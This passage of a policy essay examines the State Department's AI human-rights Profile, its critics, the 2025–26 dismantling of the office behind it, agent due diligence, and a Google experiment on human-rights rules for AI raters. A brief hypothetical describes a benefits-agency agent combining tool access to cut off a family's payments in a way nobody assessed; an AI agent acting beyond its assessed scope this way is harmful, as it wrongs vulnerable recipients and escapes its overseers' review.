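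The published text partly matches Castro's position. In a passage after the Manage actions, the bureau advised organisations to weigh benefits to human rights as well as harms, and to seek the greatest benefit possible. Its examples include detecting forced labour and reducing bias in human decisions, two uses Castro had named. But those who want to use AI must still show that it beats the less risky alternatives, whereas Castro wanted the department to give priority to deployment. The bureau's choice seems better for a system that can cut off someone's income, as long as the comparison includes the failings of the existing process. Castro's worry about delay has more force for a tool that searches satellite images for forced labour.

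*A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile* (Wells, 2024) praised the attempt to bring human rights into AI governance but called the guidelines "mere rhetoric" without concrete enforcement. Jeffrey Wells, a visiting fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, wanted monitoring, clear accountability, and incentives or penalties strong enough to change the behavior of companies that put profit first. He also found the treatment of bias thin and thought the department should redraft the document.

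Wells was right that the Profile gives companies no new reason to comply. The State Department is not a regulator, so it could not have given them one however it worded the Profile. His criticism is an argument for legislation, or for governments to require these steps of the companies they buy from. He was only partly right about bias. The Profile covers unrepresentative data, consultation with diverse teams and separate tests for fairness, but it lacks the methods and thresholds an engineer would need to know when to stop. More detailed tools were coming. O'Shaughnessy said in December 2024 that HUDERIA, an assessment method that the Council of Europe had just adopted, goes further than the AI RMF on consulting affected people and arranging remedy.

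Democratic senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Richard Durbin of Illinois called the Profile "a critical first step in protecting vulnerable populations" in a letter to Blinken on 19 September, published by Senator Welch's office (2024). They urged the department to consider how to apply the Profile to armed conflict, and to expand it if necessary. The senators were concerned about AI in weapons and targeting, and cited the war between Israel and Hamas. They asked for answers by 21 October, including the department's next steps for minimizing harm to civilians.

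The administration's main instrument for military AI was a separate political declaration on responsible use, which 56 states had endorsed by October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The senators pointed out that Israel had not endorsed it. The Profile would have needed substantial additions to fill the gap. It mentions conflict once, as a setting that can create different risks (Map 5.1), and does not mention the law of armed conflict, which governs whom a military may target and how much harm to civilians it may accept.

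## What became of the guidance, the office and the argument since December 2024

The Profile had been public for less than six months when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The revocation did not cancel the Profile, which was not legally binding. The State Department has since moved the Profile to an online archive that it does not update. Companies can still follow the recommended actions, but while the Profile stays in the archive, nobody will define "salient" or reword the action that offers redress only to "users".

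### The bureau and the envoy's office

Fick left the bureau in January 2025, a month after Donahoe. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, became its acting head. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a department-wide reorganisation. He moved the bureau from the deputy secretary's office, where it had been since its creation in 2022, to the economic growth office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive called this "a major downgrade", because the bureau lost its direct line to the deputy secretary.

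The layoffs came on 11 July, after the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on them. The department cut about 1,350 positions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). By Cybersecurity Dive's count, between nine and 11 of those laid off worked in the bureau. The department also began splitting up the rest of the bureau. The cybersecurity division was to join a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, while the division for internet governance and technical standards stayed where it was. The Office of the Coordinator for Digital Freedom, which Donahoe had led, was "effectively being closed", and many of its staff were moving to the under secretary for public diplomacy.

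Much of this account comes from anonymous sources. Neither outlet names a successor to Donahoe or reports that the department formally abolished the envoy's title, so the status of the post is less clear than the end of the office.

The department also lost expertise on AI. It fired all five civil servants in a separate envoy's office that handled diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that the bureau had expected to take on AI specialists from other parts of the department, but the cuts largely eliminated their offices.

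A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the offices facing closure "had served an outdated purpose", had strayed from their original purpose or duplicated other offices. The complaint about duplication had some basis, given the overlap with the human rights bureau and USAID, but the reorganisation spread digital policy over more parts of the department than before. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the separation of cybersecurity from digital policy "a recipe for turf wars".

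### Digital freedom as free speech

Sarah Rogers, a lawyer, became under secretary for public diplomacy in October 2025, which put her in charge of the staff who had moved from the digital freedom office. In March 2026, she told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "a primary focus of my tenure has been freedom of expression" (Rogers, *Written Testimony of Sarah B. Rogers*, 2026). Much of her public advocacy was aimed at Europe and Britain. In Semafor's *Undersecretary Sarah Rogers on free speech, Europe’s tech crackdown* (2026), the interviewers pressed her on her disputes with European governments over the social network X and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They also raised the accusation that she was helping Elon Musk, who owns X, and the far right.

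In July 2026 Rogers appeared before a Senate committee as the nominee to run the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees American government-funded broadcasters. She said she had spent her career before government "fighting for the First Amendment" (Rogers, 2026, *Statement of Sarah Rogers*). Donahoe, by contrast, had based her argument two years earlier on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

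The difference matters for AI because the First Amendment restrains governments but largely not private companies. Of the rights the Profile focuses on, it covers expression and assembly but not equal protection, and it gives people no claim against a company whose software has wrongly accused them of fraud. Donahoe's case for information integrity doesn't obviously fit this narrower meaning of digital freedom, and critics of her case would call the change an improvement.

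The two envoys' positions overlap on how far national rules should reach. Rogers told the House committee that her advocacy concerned extraterritorial measures, and Donahoe had partly agreed with Prince's objection to worldwide blocking orders.

### The Freedom Online Coalition without the United States

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 35 of them outside the UN system. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the Freedom Online Coalition in the list. Trump gave the same reason for leaving all 66, that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States". Rubio said the organisations had become "dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests", as quoted in TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*.

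The United States formally notified the coalition on 10 February in a letter to Switzerland, its chair for 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) said it regretted the decision and remained open to American re-engagement.

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist who published an article with Donahoe the following month, condemned the withdrawal a day after the order. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, considered it one of the items on the list that mattered most for American strategy. He told TechRadar that the coalition's strength lay in its members' collective voice. The coalition's statements were never binding, so the practical loss is in the members' joint preparation for UN negotiations.

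Fang and Hwang raised the objection in their analysis that other countries might see rights-based norms as the rules of an American bloc. The withdrawal makes that objection harder to raise against the coalition, but it also leaves the coalition with less influence over the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. In 2025 the Netherlands and Germany led the coalition's joint statement on AI and human rights, so other members had already taken up the subject before the Americans left.

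Trump's list included the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. It did not include the Council of Europe's convention on AI or the OECD, whose guidelines for companies the bureau had used in the Profile.

### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

The Profile takes its structure from the AI RMF, which the administration also wanted to change. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Mathias Risse, a critic of the plan, quotes the instruction in a commentary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights and notes that it appears in a section on protecting free speech and American values.

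The instruction concerns three topics, and NIST could follow it without changing the four functions or most of the numbered subcategories. Some actions in the Profile, such as publishing a policy (Govern 4.1) and planning how to withdraw a system (Govern 1.7), have nothing to do with those topics. Map 1.2 is more likely to change, because under the 2023 edition the people who define a system's context should reflect "demographic diversity". The bureau based its advice about consulting affected groups on that subcategory. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, does not use the vocabulary of diversity programmes, but its purpose is similar enough that an editor might narrow it.

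The Profile cites the January 2023 edition, so its references will remain correct for that edition even if NIST publishes a new one. But nobody is maintaining the Profile, so if NIST changes the numbering or wording, an engineer using a newer edition will have to match the two by hand.

An executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government, issued alongside the plan, makes the effect on bias testing harder to predict. It requires "ideological neutrality" and treats concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as distortions. Risse fears that agencies will drop the measures that reveal unequal treatment, and that AI used in policing and health care will then make past discrimination look neutral. But the order also lists "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" among the things it opposes. An official who counts false fraud accusations by group could fairly argue that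 the count detects such discrimination, though a more cautious official might decide the test isn't worth the trouble.

Risse describes the period as a move from advocacy for human rights in technology to "abdication". This fairly describes federal policy towards AI developers but leaves out the administration's diplomacy on speech. The plan's export policy, which promotes American chips, models and software abroad as a package, strengthens his charge. *AI must not ignore human rights*, an opinion article published in Gulf Times in September 2025, complained that American companies were making foreign AI deals with strong government backing but no human-rights commitments. It noted that such contracts could include the UNGPs, the OECD Guidelines and the principles of the Global Network Initiative (GNI).

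### Due diligence for AI agents

Since Washington withdrew, companies, campaigners and other governments have carried on the practical work. Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* records a session in which the Dutch cyber ambassador brought together the UN human rights office, the Council of Europe and two large standards bodies. Its *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* covers a workshop with speakers from Google, the telecoms company Telenor and GNI.

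GNI is an organisation, launched by technology companies and others, that works on privacy and free expression. Donahoe is a member. Its most recent account of the method, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments in the Age* (Yang, 2026), was published on 4 December and reports a discussion among members and outside researchers. GNI's periodic assessments of its member companies had raised the basic question of when a product needs a full human-rights impact assessment and when ordinary due diligence is enough. If companies already committed to the method are still asking this, others are unlikely to find it easy.

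Much of the discussion concerned AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. An agent can draw inferences about a person, move data between services and hand tasks to other agents. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) argued that this undermines consent, because someone who agrees to share data cannot foresee what an agent will later do with it. People may also struggle to find out which step harmed them, and they can hardly seek a remedy without knowing. Wisniak wanted companies to assess each use and sector separately, starting with policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected have the least power to object. One especially worrying design combines predictive targeting, biometric matching and case management in a single process with little human involvement.

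Researchers have shown that language models can infer the location, income and sex of real Reddit users with up to 85% accuracy, even from anonymised profiles. An agent with memory can also combine such inferences over months, so ECNL concludes that due diligence must "run through the entire lifecycle in an iterative manner".

The Profile is based on the same principle. The difficulty is that Map 1.1 and 3.3 have an organisation set a narrow purpose before it builds a system. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency replaced its fraud model with an agent that could read tax and housing records and write to the payments system. Even if staff had a good reason to approve each connection, the agent could combine them to stop a family's payments in a way nobody had assessed. The agency would need a new assessment each time the agent gained a tool or a new kind of data, which takes far more work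 than one review before launch.

Yang reports what practitioners recommend, but not how many companies follow the recommendations. Neither the Profile nor the UNGPs requires companies in the United States to disclose whether they do.

### Human rights as a training target

Due diligence guides the people who build and run AI. Three Google employees, one in policy and two in research, have tried applying human rights to the system itself. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes their experiment in alignment, the field concerned with making AI act on human values and intentions. In one common training method, a second AI model rates the first model's answers against written rules, and the ratings serve as rewards that shape the first model's later behaviour. The experiment tested whether those rules could come from the Universal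 Declaration.

They wrote 100 simulated cases in which an agent fails at a task. Two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, then rated the failures under two sets of rules. One was built from the Declaration and the main principles of human rights law. The other, AIR 2024, compiles safety rules from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines. Under the human-rights rules, the models also had to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone.

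In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent whether a new self-locking surgical suture can be patented. The agent overlooks an earlier design in a Japanese manual and wrongly answers yes. The rater caught the error under both sets of rules. Under AIR 2024, the rater treated it as a liability problem and recommended adding disclaimers and consulting a patent attorney. Under the human-rights rules, the rater noted that a patent could keep an affordable device from patients, and suggested consulting medical and legal experts and considering humanitarian licences.

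Vazquez Llorente and colleagues conclude that human rights direct attention to people other than the user, which the Profile's wording on redress had failed to do. The test for whether harm can be undone also directly applies the UNGPs' rule on severity.

The result is modest, though. The experiment did not train an agent on the ratings, so it does not show that such an agent would behave better. The raters were small models, well behind the best available when the article appeared. A rater told to consider vulnerable people will also mention them more often than one that is not, so the instructions nearly guaranteed the difference between the two sets of comments. A stronger test would train two agents, one on each set of rules, and have independent human-rights lawyers judge how they handled new cases.

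In the suture example, neither comment, as the researchers describe it, includes an instruction to search foreign documents more carefully, although the agent's actual mistake was not searching them carefully enough. The human-rights comment also implicitly favours one right over another. Article 27 of the Declaration protects an inventor's material interests in scientific work, while Article 25 covers health. The researchers acknowledge the general difficulty and propose rules that would stop agents from balancing rights by themselves and refer them to court decisions and local legal frameworks. Courts in different countries disagree, so someone would still have to choose which decisions the agent should follow.

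### Donahoe after government

Donahoe returned to Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator as an affiliated scholar. According to her Stanford biography, the incubator's research priorities include "technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms and standards", which is close to what the Google researchers attempted. She is also vice chair of the board of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democracy abroad.

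She has a commercial interest in the subject too. She is managing partner of Sympatico Ventures, according to Tech Policy Press, and her World Economic Forum biography says her "current work and investments" centre on AI alignment research, AI assurance technologies and new forms of governance. Assurance means testing whether AI systems work as they should. Companies that sell it stand to gain when governments demand more of it, as Donahoe now recommends.

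She makes that recommendation in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* (Donahoe and Komaitis, 2026), an article timed for India's AI summit in February 2026. The article addresses "middle powers", countries with capable governments but no prospect of leading the AI market. Donahoe and Komaitis argue that these countries need to be able to inspect the AI systems they buy and replace them if necessary, but don't need to build their own frontier models. They consider a government dependent rather than sovereign if it cannot move its health or welfare systems to another supplier at reasonable cost.

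Their remedy is open technical standards, meaning shared rules for how AI systems connect, keep records and exchange data. They want governments to take part in the bodies that write these standards and to require open interfaces in public contracts. They also propose enforceable rules on logging, evaluation and human oversight, and public money for open-source software that links models together. Finally, they propose that countries form groups large enough to make global suppliers comply.

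In June 2024 Donahoe called digital sovereignty a mirage. She has since moved from warning governments against the term to advising them on how to achieve sovereignty, at a time when the American government was withdrawing from the partnerships she had offered as the alternative. But she and Komaitis still reject isolation and credit the internet's success to its open architecture, and they now use "sovereignty" to mean the freedom to choose and leave a supplier.

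The larger change is in the basis of the argument. The 2019 article relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 article does not mention human rights. It refers to "national terms" and "domestic priorities", and relies on the buying power of blocs. But one short article on standards is weak evidence that she has abandoned her earlier view, and the Incubator still lists human rights among its purposes.

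The new argument strengthens the old one on enforcement, its weakest point. A supplier can ignore the Profile but risks losing the sale if it ignores a contract. A welfare ministry could require error counts by group, complete logs and an appeals process before it paid for a fraud-detection model, and the logs would help a wrongly accused recipient prove the mistake. But open standards do not make a ministry ask for any of this, and an authoritarian government could use the same interfaces to change suppliers of surveillance software. Donahoe and Komaitis's plan gives the power to switch suppliers to the government that buys the system, so a person the system misjudges still needs a right to challenge the decision.
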